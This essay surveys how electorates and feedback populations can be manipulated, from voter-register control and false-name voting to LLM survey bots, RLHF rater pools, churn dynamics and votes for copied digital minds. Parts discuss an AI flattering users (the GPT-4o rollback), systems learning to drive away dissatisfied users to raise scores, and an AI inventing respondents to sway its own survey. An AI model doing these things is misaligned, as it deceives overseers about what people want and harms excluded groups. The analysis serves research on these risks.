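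Under the Condorcet rule, removing one voter may help the official's favourite against one rival and hurt it against another, so the official needs a set of removals that lets the favourite win every contest. With many options, the number of combinations is enormous. Stopping an option from winning is easier because it only has to lose or tie one contest, and the official can check its rivals one at a time.

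This difficulty offers little protection in an election with few options. In the 23-voter example used earlier to compare voting rules, majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beat both others. The official can work out by hand which voters to remove to make any of the three win. Removing two of the voters who rank the options A, C, B makes B the winner, by 11 to 10 against A and 13 to 8 against C. Removing the four who rank them A, B, C makes C the winner, and removing eight of the nine who rank them B, C, A makes A the winner.

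Even with many options, NP-completeness means only that some cases are hard, and the official may face an easy one. Similarly, Yang and Dimitrov found that several control problems for membership rules are hard in general but manageable when the outsider wants only a few people admitted. A group that wants protection from the official needs to take away the official's power over the register instead of relying on a complicated count.

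### Voting under many names

An official who adds voters needs real people who are willing to vote the way the official wants. On the internet, one person may be able to open many accounts instead. This can make a vote almost useless unless the voting rule gives people no reason to use extra accounts.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identifies every deterministic or randomized voting rule that treats all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or staying away. With some fixed probability, each of these rules ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if voters disagree, a coin toss decides between the two.

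Suppose 1,000 voters all rank three options A, B, C, and the rule never ignores the votes. It draws each pair with a probability of one third. A wins when the pair is A and B or A and C, so it wins two thirds of the time, and B wins the other third. If one more voter has the opposite ranking, C, B, A, every pair is contested and each option wins a third of the time, so that voter cancels the effect of the other 1,000. With ten options, even a unanimous favourite would win only a fifth of the time.

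Extra votes have no effect under such a rule because the outcome depends only on whether anyone disagrees, and a person needs just one account to disagree.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) considers the weaker condition that nobody can gain by casting extra copies of their sincere vote. Without using chance, no voting rule can meet this condition, treat all options alike and ensure that voting never harms the voter. For example, when two options get one vote each, a rule that can't toss a coin has to favour one of the options or one of the voters.

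A group could accept a rule that favours one option, such as leaving things as they are. If a change passes only when every voter supports it, neither supporters nor opponents gain anything by voting twice. But anyone who gets a single vote can block every change.

A rule can give more weight to the number of votes if extra accounts cost money. Suppose that each extra account costs a cheat £1 and that winning is worth £1,000 to them. In a choice between A and B, let A's chance of winning be 50% plus 0.1 percentage points for each vote by which it leads, up to 100%. An extra vote then adds at most £1 to the cheat's expected gain, which is no more than the account costs. A is certain to win if it leads by at least 500 votes. In an honest electorate of a million with 51% for A, it leads by 20,000, so the majority's choice wins.

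This protection weakens as accounts become cheaper. If an account costs a penny, each vote can change the chance of winning by only 0.001 percentage points, so a side needs a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning. Several cheats who share the cost and the prize could also do better than one acting alone. Designers who use such a rule need reliable estimates of what an account costs and how much someone would pay to win.

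### AI respondents in surveys

Language models may reduce the cost of creating a convincing false identity, and online surveys give some evidence of how much. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state. It stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The main tests used OpenAI's o4-mini.

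The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to filter out bots and careless people. In all, Westwood analysed 43,800 evaluations of the program's answers to 139 questions. One question asked humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models usually did too.

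The invented people were mostly consistent. Those with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, compared with 30% for those who had not finished high school. Reported rents rose with income, and people over 65 said they had children but spent no time at children's sports events. But the overall score on state capitals, about 75%, was too high for typical Americans. The program also never endorsed two items on a scale measuring people's desire for chaos, which Westwood attributes partly to the model's safety training. Such flaws might help researchers detect a large group of false respondents, but they are hard to use to identify a single one. Models have also improved considerably since he ran the tests.

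Westwood reports that someone could instruct the program to push a poll towards a chosen result. This may not take many false respondents. If 1,000 real people split 520 to 480, adding 41 false supporters of the losing side reverses the result, even though the false respondents make up less than 4% of the enlarged sample.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed something narrower than his title suggests. His program could complete a survey it was given, but it did not have to join a survey company's panel, build up a credible history and avoid detection over many surveys. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track respondents over time, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across accounts. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that others can't check the main result because Westwood withheld his code. One of them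 works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction between completing a survey and remaining undetected in a panel is sound.

Westwood's results show that a coherent set of answers is no longer good evidence of a human respondent, but not how many respondents in real panels are AI programs. He cites an industry estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but this covers fraud of every kind. He reports that 34.3% of people in a 2024 Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Those were real people getting help, so they don't add anyone to the count, although their answers may reflect the model's views as well as their own.

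An AI system that learned people's preferences from open surveys would be vulnerable to the same attack. If it could also create accounts, it could answer its own survey. No one could then tell from the answers alone whether they came from a satisfied population or from a large number of invented people.

### One credential per person

If answers can't establish that a respondent is a person, another kind of proof is needed. Steven Adler and colleagues described one approach, personhood credentials, in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without giving their name. Cryptography gives each holder a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't use the credential to link their records about that person. But nobody can use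 one credential to open two accounts on the same site.

This protects a person's privacy from websites more than from the issuer. To refuse second applications, the issuer has to tell people apart, which may mean collecting identity documents or scans of the face or eyes. A leak would do lasting harm, because people can't replace their eyes as they can a password. A political dissident may also have good reason not to apply to a government office, even if the cryptography works.

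Others may be unable to apply because they have no documents, no suitable phone or no issuer nearby. Leaving them out can change a result just as false accounts can. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people favour B and 490 favour A. If 50 people can't get a credential, and 45 of them favour B, then A wins by 485 to 465. An issuer that wanted this result could get it by closing a few offices. Having several issuers makes this harder, but a person could then get a credential from each and vote several times. Issuers can prevent this by comparing their records, but that puts privacy at risk.

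A credential also can't show who is using it, since its holder may sell it, lend it or let an AI program answer for them. An attacker would have to recruit real people instead of inventing them, which costs more and leaves more witnesses, but vote buying is an old practice. The scheme would also exclude digital minds by design, even if they have a claim to a vote.

Checks on survey respondents in 2026 mostly fell well short of this. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, a comment from that January, reports that most research platforms asked for little evidence that a respondent was human. Prolific was stricter and advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This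 illustrates the limit of an identity check, which can connect an account to a person without showing who wrote the answers. The figure doesn't measure AI use, though, because people copy text for many reasons.

### What has to stay out of reach

Each of these rules blocks some ways of changing the electorate only if the manipulator lacks control over something else.

| Rule | What it can prevent | What the manipulator must not control |
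|---|---|---|
| Members vote on newcomers | Strangers joining at will | Enough current members to admit the first allies |
| Self-identification | Officials or members rejecting people who say they belong | How many people can make a claim, and what they gain by it |
| Other people must vouch | A lone impostor joining | Enough people to vouch for the impostor |
| Change requires unanimity | Extra votes forcing a change through | Even one vote, if the aim is to block change |
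| Extra accounts are costly | One person profitably casting many votes | The price of an account |
| One credential per person | One person holding many accounts | The issuer, and people willing to lend their credentials |
| A fixed list of members | Later arrivals and departures changing the count | The date of the list, and the records behind it |

A capable AI system might control more of the things that determine membership than a human politician could. It might open accounts cheaply, pay people to vouch for it and persuade members to admit its allies, all at once. So designers can't assume that a rule that has worked in a club or a small town will work for such a system.

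Combining membership rules gives more protection if different bodies control them. Suppose a newcomer needs both a credential and the approval of current members, and an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each check. If the two are independent, the chance of capturing both is 1%. If the members elect the head of the office that issues credentials, an attacker who wins over the members may capture both checks, and the chance of that could be close to 10%.

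## Whom AI systems learn from, and how they change that population

Few developers of language models use a formal rule for deciding whose preferences count. The people whose preferences shape a model are mostly paid raters, users who leave feedback and, occasionally, members of the public whom a company invites to take part. Once the model is in use, it also affects who keeps using it, and so whose preferences it may learn from next.

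### Paid raters and users

Conitzer and colleagues say that research teams have found many of their raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and through firms such as Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. These raters are available, willing to work for the pay offered and able to follow instructions, but they may otherwise differ a lot from the people the model will affect. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to pick a representative group. Stakeholders could also elect representatives, or pass their right to give feedback to someone else, who could pass it on in turn.

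Users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down select themselves. Unless the developer corrects for it, someone who rates fifty answers counts fifty times as much as someone who rates one, much as Tay's most persistent users had the most influence. People who left because they disliked the model don't count at all. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company thought that adding users' ratings to the training reward might have contributed.

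### From raters to a wider public

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model has to generalise from raters' judgments to answers and prompts that no rater saw, and to users who were never raters. The theorems they survey mostly concern the population the raters come from. If the users come from a different population, a reward model can represent the raters perfectly and still misrepresent the users.

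With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the standard method would rank answers by a version of the Borda count. An answer's score depends on how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

The next stage of training can make the model almost always give an answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a share *p* of raters prefers the first. The standard method gives the first answer a higher reward than the second, by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Training then multiplies the odds of the first answer by (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The table shows how often the trained model would give the first answer.

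| Raters who prefer the first answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |

With β at 10, replacing 10% of raters can reduce the first answer's share of responses from 88% to 12%. A company that changes its rating contractor could therefore change its model's behaviour considerably even if what the public wants stays the same.

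Even a well-chosen pool of raters may reveal little if each rater makes only one comparison. If half choose each answer, they might all be indifferent, or they might be split into two camps with strong, opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell such populations apart.

How many judgments a developer needs depends on how flexible the model is. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats alignment as a case of a sample deciding for a population, as a jury does. Each item in the sample is one person's preference on one issue. For yes-or-no issues, the sample represents the population to within an error ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if its size is at least

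(*c*/ε²) · *V* · (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here *c* is a constant and *V*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how easily the set of policies under consideration can fit arbitrary data. A flexible model can match the views of the people in the sample without matching anyone else's, so it needs a larger sample. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many judgments.

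Qiu's result assumes that the developer draws people at random from a population that stays the same. If certain people never enter the sample, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what everyone else wants. If the model drives people away after sampling, the guarantee still applies to the original population. That may be an advantage, since the people who left keep their influence until the next round of training.

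Pooling everyone's feedback anonymously can also give minority groups too little weight. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each person's preferences separately and combine them by an explicit rule. They summarise the consequences of a model's choices in a vector ψ and person *n*'s preferences in a vector θ<sub>n</sub>, so that the person's welfare is the product θ<sub>n</sub>·ψ. The developer can then maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They illustrate these rules with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems.

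These limits protect only the people on the developer's list. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by misreporting what they want. But a group that makes up 30% of the lottery has a 30% chance of getting its way, so it gains by adding people who agree with it or removing people who don't.

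### Inviting the public

According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a small number of developers set most of the values that AI models follow, and the public has little chance to contribute. The paper describes an experiment meant to change this, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write the principles for a language model, then trained a model on the result.

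They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools didn't let them match by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about 42% had not, and AI systems may affect them too.

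The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, which left 275 statements.

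To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups whose members voted similarly. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72.

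The size of each group doesn't affect this score. Suppose 95% of a group of 900 agree with a statement but only 20% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 87.5%, but the statement scores 0.19 and fails. Enlarging the majority wouldn't help it pass, provided the sorting still produced the same groups. The score is vulnerable to changes in the sorting. If a few dozen people voted differently enough from everyone else to form a third group, and half of them rejected a statement that scored 0.81, its score would fall to about 0.4. AI programs posing as survey respondents could try this, although they would first have to get past the survey company.

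The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the feedback from paid raters on which answers were helpful. The public's principles therefore replaced only part of the human judgment used to train the model.

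| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with the opinions of US political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

Another set of paid raters compared the models in conversation. Their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness. These raters lived in the United States and earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

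The model trained on the public's principles answered political questions less like the public. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, its answers fit the participants' wish for impartiality. People's own opinions can differ from what they want an AI system to say, so a close match with public opinion is a poor test of whether a system serves the public.

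OpenAI began similar work on its Model Spec. When it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed the behaviour of its models and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a larger exercise in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

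A reasoning model applied the Model Spec to the same answers, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the reasoning model. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts and supplied the answers.

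OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. In one method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In another, a reasoning model proposed changes and selected those that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The review also considered risks that individual rankings couldn't reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants to approve the final wording, so their role was advisory.

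In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback of this kind to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. Such exercises can correct for some gaps in who rates answers or uses a product. They protect less well if the company repeats them with its current customers, because the people its earlier decisions drove away would no longer be there to object.

### Retention and arrivals

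A system that learns from its users can change the group it learns from by serving some of them badly. Let *n*<sub>t</sub> be the number of users from some group in month *t*, *r* the group's retention (the share who stay until the next month) and *b* the number who arrive each month. Then

*n*<sub>t+1</sub> = *r* · *n*<sub>t</sub> + *b*.

The group stops growing or shrinking when departures equal arrivals, that is, when (1 − *r*)*n* = *b*. Its size is then *b*/(1 − *r*).

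Suppose two groups, A and B, each gain 80 users a month. A service that suits both equally well retains 80% of each group's users. A second service suits A better and B worse, retaining 90% of A and 60% of B.

| | Equal service | Unequal service |
|---|---|---|
| Settled size of group A | 80/0.2 = 400 | 80/0.1 = 800 |
| Settled size of group B | 80/0.2 = 400 | 80/0.4 = 200 |
| All users | 800 | 1,000 |
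| Share of all users who stay each month | 80% | 84% |
| Average of the two groups' retention rates | 80% | 75% |

The unequal service ends up with more users and a higher overall retention rate, so a company with a growth target would choose it. But it serves group B much worse, and half of the people who try it belong to that group. The overall rate doesn't show this because most of group B has left. The company can see the problem by averaging the two groups' rates, but only if it knows who belongs to which group.

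Growth doesn't always favour unequal service. If the unequal service raised group A's retention to only 85%, it would settle at about 733 users, fewer than the equal service. The example also assumes that arrivals stay constant. If people in group B warned their friends, fewer people would join group B and it would shrink further, making the unequal service less attractive to a company that wants growth.

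The advantage also takes time to appear. If a company with 400 users in each group switches to the unequal service, it has 760 users a month later, because group B loses people faster than group A gains them. The total stays below 800 for six months and reaches about 814 in the seventh. A system that maximised next month's users would therefore keep the equal service, whereas one with a one-year horizon would switch.

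### Minority groups that shrink

In the example, the company chooses how well to serve each group. Ordinary machine learning can determine this without anyone intending it, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They used the same equation for the number of users in each group but let retention depend on how well the current model served that group. After each round, a developer trains a new model to minimise the average loss, or error, over the remaining users. A smaller group contributes less to the average, so the new model tends to serve it worse, and more of its members leave.

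A group can almost disappear even if it didn't begin as a minority. In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similar accuracy. Random variation then left one with slightly fewer users, and training began to favour the larger group. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost disappeared.

A simpler case shows why equality can be unstable. Suppose a service must choose one number, group A wants −1, group B wants +1, and each user's loss is the square of the distance between that number and what they want. With equal groups, the best choice is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues set retention at e<sup>−loss</sup>, or about 37% here. If group A becomes slightly larger, the best choice moves towards −1, so group A keeps more of its users and group B keeps fewer. A small difference in size grows by about 10% in each of the first few rounds, and the service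 ends up giving one group almost exactly what it wants.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes that overall accuracy can rise as a badly served minority shrinks, because the minority counts for less in the average. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one group and 60% for another. If the second group falls from half of the users to a fifth, overall accuracy rises from 75% to 84%. Even if accuracy for the second group also drops to 50%, overall accuracy still rises to 82%.

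Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst of many possible reweightings of the users instead of the ordinary average. In practice, training ignores users whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for everyone else. With a threshold of 2, users with losses of 1.5, 3 and 5 contribute 0, 1 and 9, so the worst-served people have the most influence. The developer has to choose how small a group to protect, but doesn't need to know which groups exist.

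In their simulations, ordinary training usually failed the minority after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy at about 80%. They also used both methods to train autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. A thousand people on Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it.

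For people assigned tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would stay from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both figures for the other group. If those rates held every month and arrivals were constant, the method would eventually double the number of minority users, because the share leaving each month would fall from 30% to 15%. But the researchers simulated the long-term effects because a live experiment would have cost too much. People's statements that they would stay are also weaker evidence than whether they actually stay, and the researchers assigned each person a dialect that might not have been their own.

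The robust method can't bring back a group that has stopped arriving, and its guarantee requires a steady supply of newcomers from every group. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an adversary can create data that looks like a badly served minority. The method would give these false accounts more weight than ordinary users, so an attacker with many of them could pull the model towards whatever they wanted. The researchers also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

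### Users who can choose between services

People who leave one service may find a better one. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that each improve their predictions for their current users, while users gradually move to whichever service suits them best. It proves that in the stable outcomes, each group of users ends up entirely with one service. It also finds that users get better predictions when there are several services than when there is only one.

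Suppose three groups of equal size want a service set to 0, 4 and 10 respectively, and each group's loss is again the squared distance. A single service does best at about 4.7, which gives a total loss of about 50.7. With two services, one can settle at 2 for the first two groups and the other at 10 for the third, which reduces the total to 8.

The users might not reach that outcome. One service could instead settle at 0 for the first group and the other at 7 for the other two, with a total loss of 18. This arrangement is also stable, because the middle group is 3 away from its own service and 4 from the other, so it has no reason to switch. Dean and colleagues showed that the best arrangement is normally one of the stable ones, but where the users end up depends on where they start.

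The same model can describe tasks instead of people. Dean and colleagues imagine one language model good at creative writing and another good at homework questions. People take each kind of task to the better model, which then gets more data on what it already does well. Someone who uses both influences each, but mostly on the tasks they bring to it.

Segmentation makes each service's users a poor guide to what the public wants. In the example, a company at 10 would find all its users perfectly satisfied, although two thirds of the population would dislike its service. This matters most if the company uses their feedback to design something for everyone, such as a system for a public agency. Competition also does little to help a group that no company serves well. Its members may have to choose between a bad service and none.

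### Whether systems exploit the shift

These results don't show whether an AI system would change its users to improve its score. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed, hidden and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A short-sighted system may never learn to drive users away, even if doing so would improve its performance, because the reward comes too late to affect its training.

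They tested this with a game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and the one before it.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward but lowers the next one by 1. A system that maximizes only its present reward should therefore defect, even though constant cooperation yields more reward over time. The company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to accept fewer users for a few months to gain more later.

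Systems trained in the ordinary way to maximise the present reward almost always defected, as intended. But many learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the copying of high scorers that sped up the drift in their news simulation, even though nobody had changed the reward or told the systems to look ahead. A system that happened to cooperate left itself in a better position, scored well later and was copied. Cooperation sometimes persisted without any copying when the systems were trained with a different method, Q-learning. In three of five runs, these systems kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

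Krueger and colleagues found similar results in a prediction task, where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. In both tasks, they largely removed the effect by moving each system to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another system benefited from its earlier choices. This did not work well in their simulated news service.

The news service provides the most direct evidence about changes in a system's users. Its audience narrowed even without population-based training, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that the recommenders were exploiting it. Comparing recommenders with the same accuracy gives better evidence. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training changed their audience more than the others did, and below 60% they changed it less. This suggests that the copying step in population-based training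 favoured recommenders that gained from a changed audience, but only among those that predicted well.

A company can make the same kind of selection by hand if it tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the most users. In the earlier example, a company that compared user numbers after six months would choose the equal service, and one that waited seven months would choose the unequal one. Neither the engineers nor the model would need to intend for group B to leave.

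The evidence is therefore strongest that a system's users can shift in response to how well it serves them. Hashimoto, Krueger and Dean's teams all found this in mathematical models or simulations, and the autocomplete study adds what people said they would do. Training can reward such a shift because an average score rises when users with below-average scores leave, and the experiments with copying show that some methods let simple systems benefit from this. But the recommenders in those experiments were small networks that predicted clicks. They did not plan to drive anyone away, so their behaviour is not evidence that a system would do so deliberately.

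A language-model agent that can plan might not need many rounds of training to discover that removing dissatisfied users raises its score. To test whether it would remove them for that reason, researchers could ask an agent to raise users' average satisfaction and give it a legitimate way to remove accounts. They would score one version of the agent on current users and another on a fixed list that included everyone removed. If both versions removed dissatisfied users at the same rate, the removals would probably be a side effect of something else. If only the first did so, the scoring would be the likely cause. Evidence of a deliberate strategy would be stronger if the agent used a removal method it had never met in training, and stopped when told that removed users would still count. Path-specific objectives are meant to take away the reward for such a strategy, so the same test could show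 whether they work.

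## Whether copied or manufactured minds should have votes

A company can drive away only as many dissatisfied users as it has, but it could copy satisfied ones without that limit. If digital minds had votes, someone with enough computers could create a majority for almost anything. Deleting fake accounts wouldn't solve this, because each copy, unlike an invented survey respondent, might be a real individual with its own claim to be counted.

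Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If it does neither, political power goes to whoever can make the most voters. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) had already pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a large digital majority would control welfare payments and the system of property rights.

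Human societies can combine equal votes with the freedom to have children because children take a long time to raise and may disagree with their parents. Suppose 60 voters support option A and 40 support option B. A B-supporter who can make exact copies of themselves needs 21 copies to win. If B-supporters have children instead, and each child has a 75% chance of voting as its parents do, each child narrows A's lead by half a vote on average. B-supporters would then need more than 40 extra children and have to wait 18 years for them to grow up.

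### Moral status and political power

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. This principle seems to rule out treating copies differently. Yet Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society might give copies made through illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds that came about in another way.

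They reconcile the two by separating moral status from treatment. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, even though an older patient matters just as much. Similarly, limiting the copies' votes could reduce the incentive to make copies and protect everyone else, without implying that the copies' suffering matters less. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related point about welfare payments. Disabled people receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair discrimination.

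A vote gives its holder power over other people, so there can be reasons to limit voting that don't apply to medical care or protection from cruelty. Children and foreign visitors have full moral status without a vote. But children grow up and visitors can usually vote at home, whereas a copy might never get a vote anywhere. Denying a copy the vote also penalizes it for what its maker did, just as laws that kept children born outside marriage from inheriting penalized them for what their parents did.

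Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept a rule if it applied to humans in the same position. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, we would change our constitutions to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". This is a good test for prejudice against machines, but the people answering have not yet been copied, and someone who woke up as the hundredth duplicate might answer differently.

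They also consider protecting humans by creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold human rights and privileges. They ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent in this way, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect existing institutions. One difference is that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. But it doesn't follow that the programmer may also give those preferences votes. A majority designed to favour humans would still be manufactured, and anyone able to build it could build one for another purpose.

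### Patiency and agency

The all-affected and all-subjected principles both define membership in the demos by how a decision relates to a person. Democratic theorists who have applied them to AI argue that this relation can't settle who belongs. Laws about AI affect AI systems, and any system with a goal has interests in the thin sense that some events help it reach the goal and others hinder it, but viruses have interests in this sense too.

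The all-affected principle needs a condition of *patiency*, which means having interests that deserve political concern for one's own sake. One version requires the capacity to form and pursue a plan of life. This would exclude young children and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, implying that their interests don't deserve political concern. Some theorists find it more plausible to require only consciousness.

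The all-subjected principle needs a condition of *agency*. On its simplest legal reading, only a legal person can be subject to the law, but legislators can give that status to almost anything, and some legal systems have given it to rivers. A parliament could then bring today's AI systems into the demos by declaring them legal persons, or keep out every future one by refusing to. A stricter reading excludes rivers, because it requires the ability to comply with the law and to recognise its authority as legitimate, which takes moral judgment.

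The theorists conclude that a member of the demos needs both patiency and agency. A conscious machine that couldn't make political judgments would be like an animal, whose interests deserve concern but which can't vote. A machine that reasoned well about the law but experienced nothing would have no interest in freedom that a vote could protect. Today's systems are much better at following rules and discussing morality than those of the early 2020s, when the theorists wrote, but this doesn't show that they are conscious. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

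Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reject the requirement of consciousness. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's account of a person as someone who has two moral powers. One is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that an AI system could have both without feeling anything, and that it would then be a person with valid claims of its own. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't make equal standing depend on a disputed theory of the mind. They don't think current systems have these powers.

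Even so, they don't conclude that artificial persons should have the same rights as humans. They think society would have to reconsider what its members owe one another, partly because artificial persons would differ from humans in personal identity and in what they need to continue existing. Both differences matter for voting, because "one person, one vote" requires a way to tell one person from another.

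Neither account settles how many votes a group of copies should have. If one copy meets the conditions, so do the others. The conditions also give developers some control over the electorate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect the two moral powers to appear only if developers deliberately build them in, so a company that wanted capable workers without political claims could leave out one of the powers.

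### Sharing one vote among copies

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the forum LessWrong how democracy could survive in a world of "ems", human minds running as software. The replies to his post, *Ideas wanted*, contain early versions of several rules for copies. The table shows the result under each type of rule if one of the 40 B-supporters is a digital mind that makes 21 exact copies of itself.

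| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind has one vote | 60 | 61 |
| Copies share the original's vote | 60 | 40 |
| Copies vote after a delay | 60 | 40 at first, 61 later |
| Five new minds a year get a licence and a vote | 60 | 40 at first, 61 in the fifth year if B-supporters get every licence |
| Digital minds have no vote | 60 | 39 |

One participant in Armstrong's discussion proposed that whenever a voter makes a copy, the two split the voter's power. If one vote is split equally among *n* minds, each has 1/*n* of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the creator might have to share a vote with the copies. Splitting the vote removes the gain from copying oneself, but it creates a gain from copying other people.

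Suppose an attacker steals the scan of an A-supporter and makes nine copies, all altered to support B. The victim keeps a tenth of a vote and the copies get the other nine tenths. Doing this to 12 of the 60 A-supporters moves 10.8 votes, and B wins by 50.8 to 49.2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a ban on simulating any living person without their consent, which would make this attack illegal. But Bostrom and Shulman note that requiring consent does little to protect a mind that someone has designed to consent.

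The rule must also cover what happens to a copy's share of the vote when someone deletes the copy. If the share returns to the surviving copies, the owner of an undecided mind can make ten copies, show each of them different arguments, and delete all but one that comes to favour B, which then has a whole vote. If the share disappears instead, an opponent who deletes nine of ten copies destroys nine tenths of a vote.

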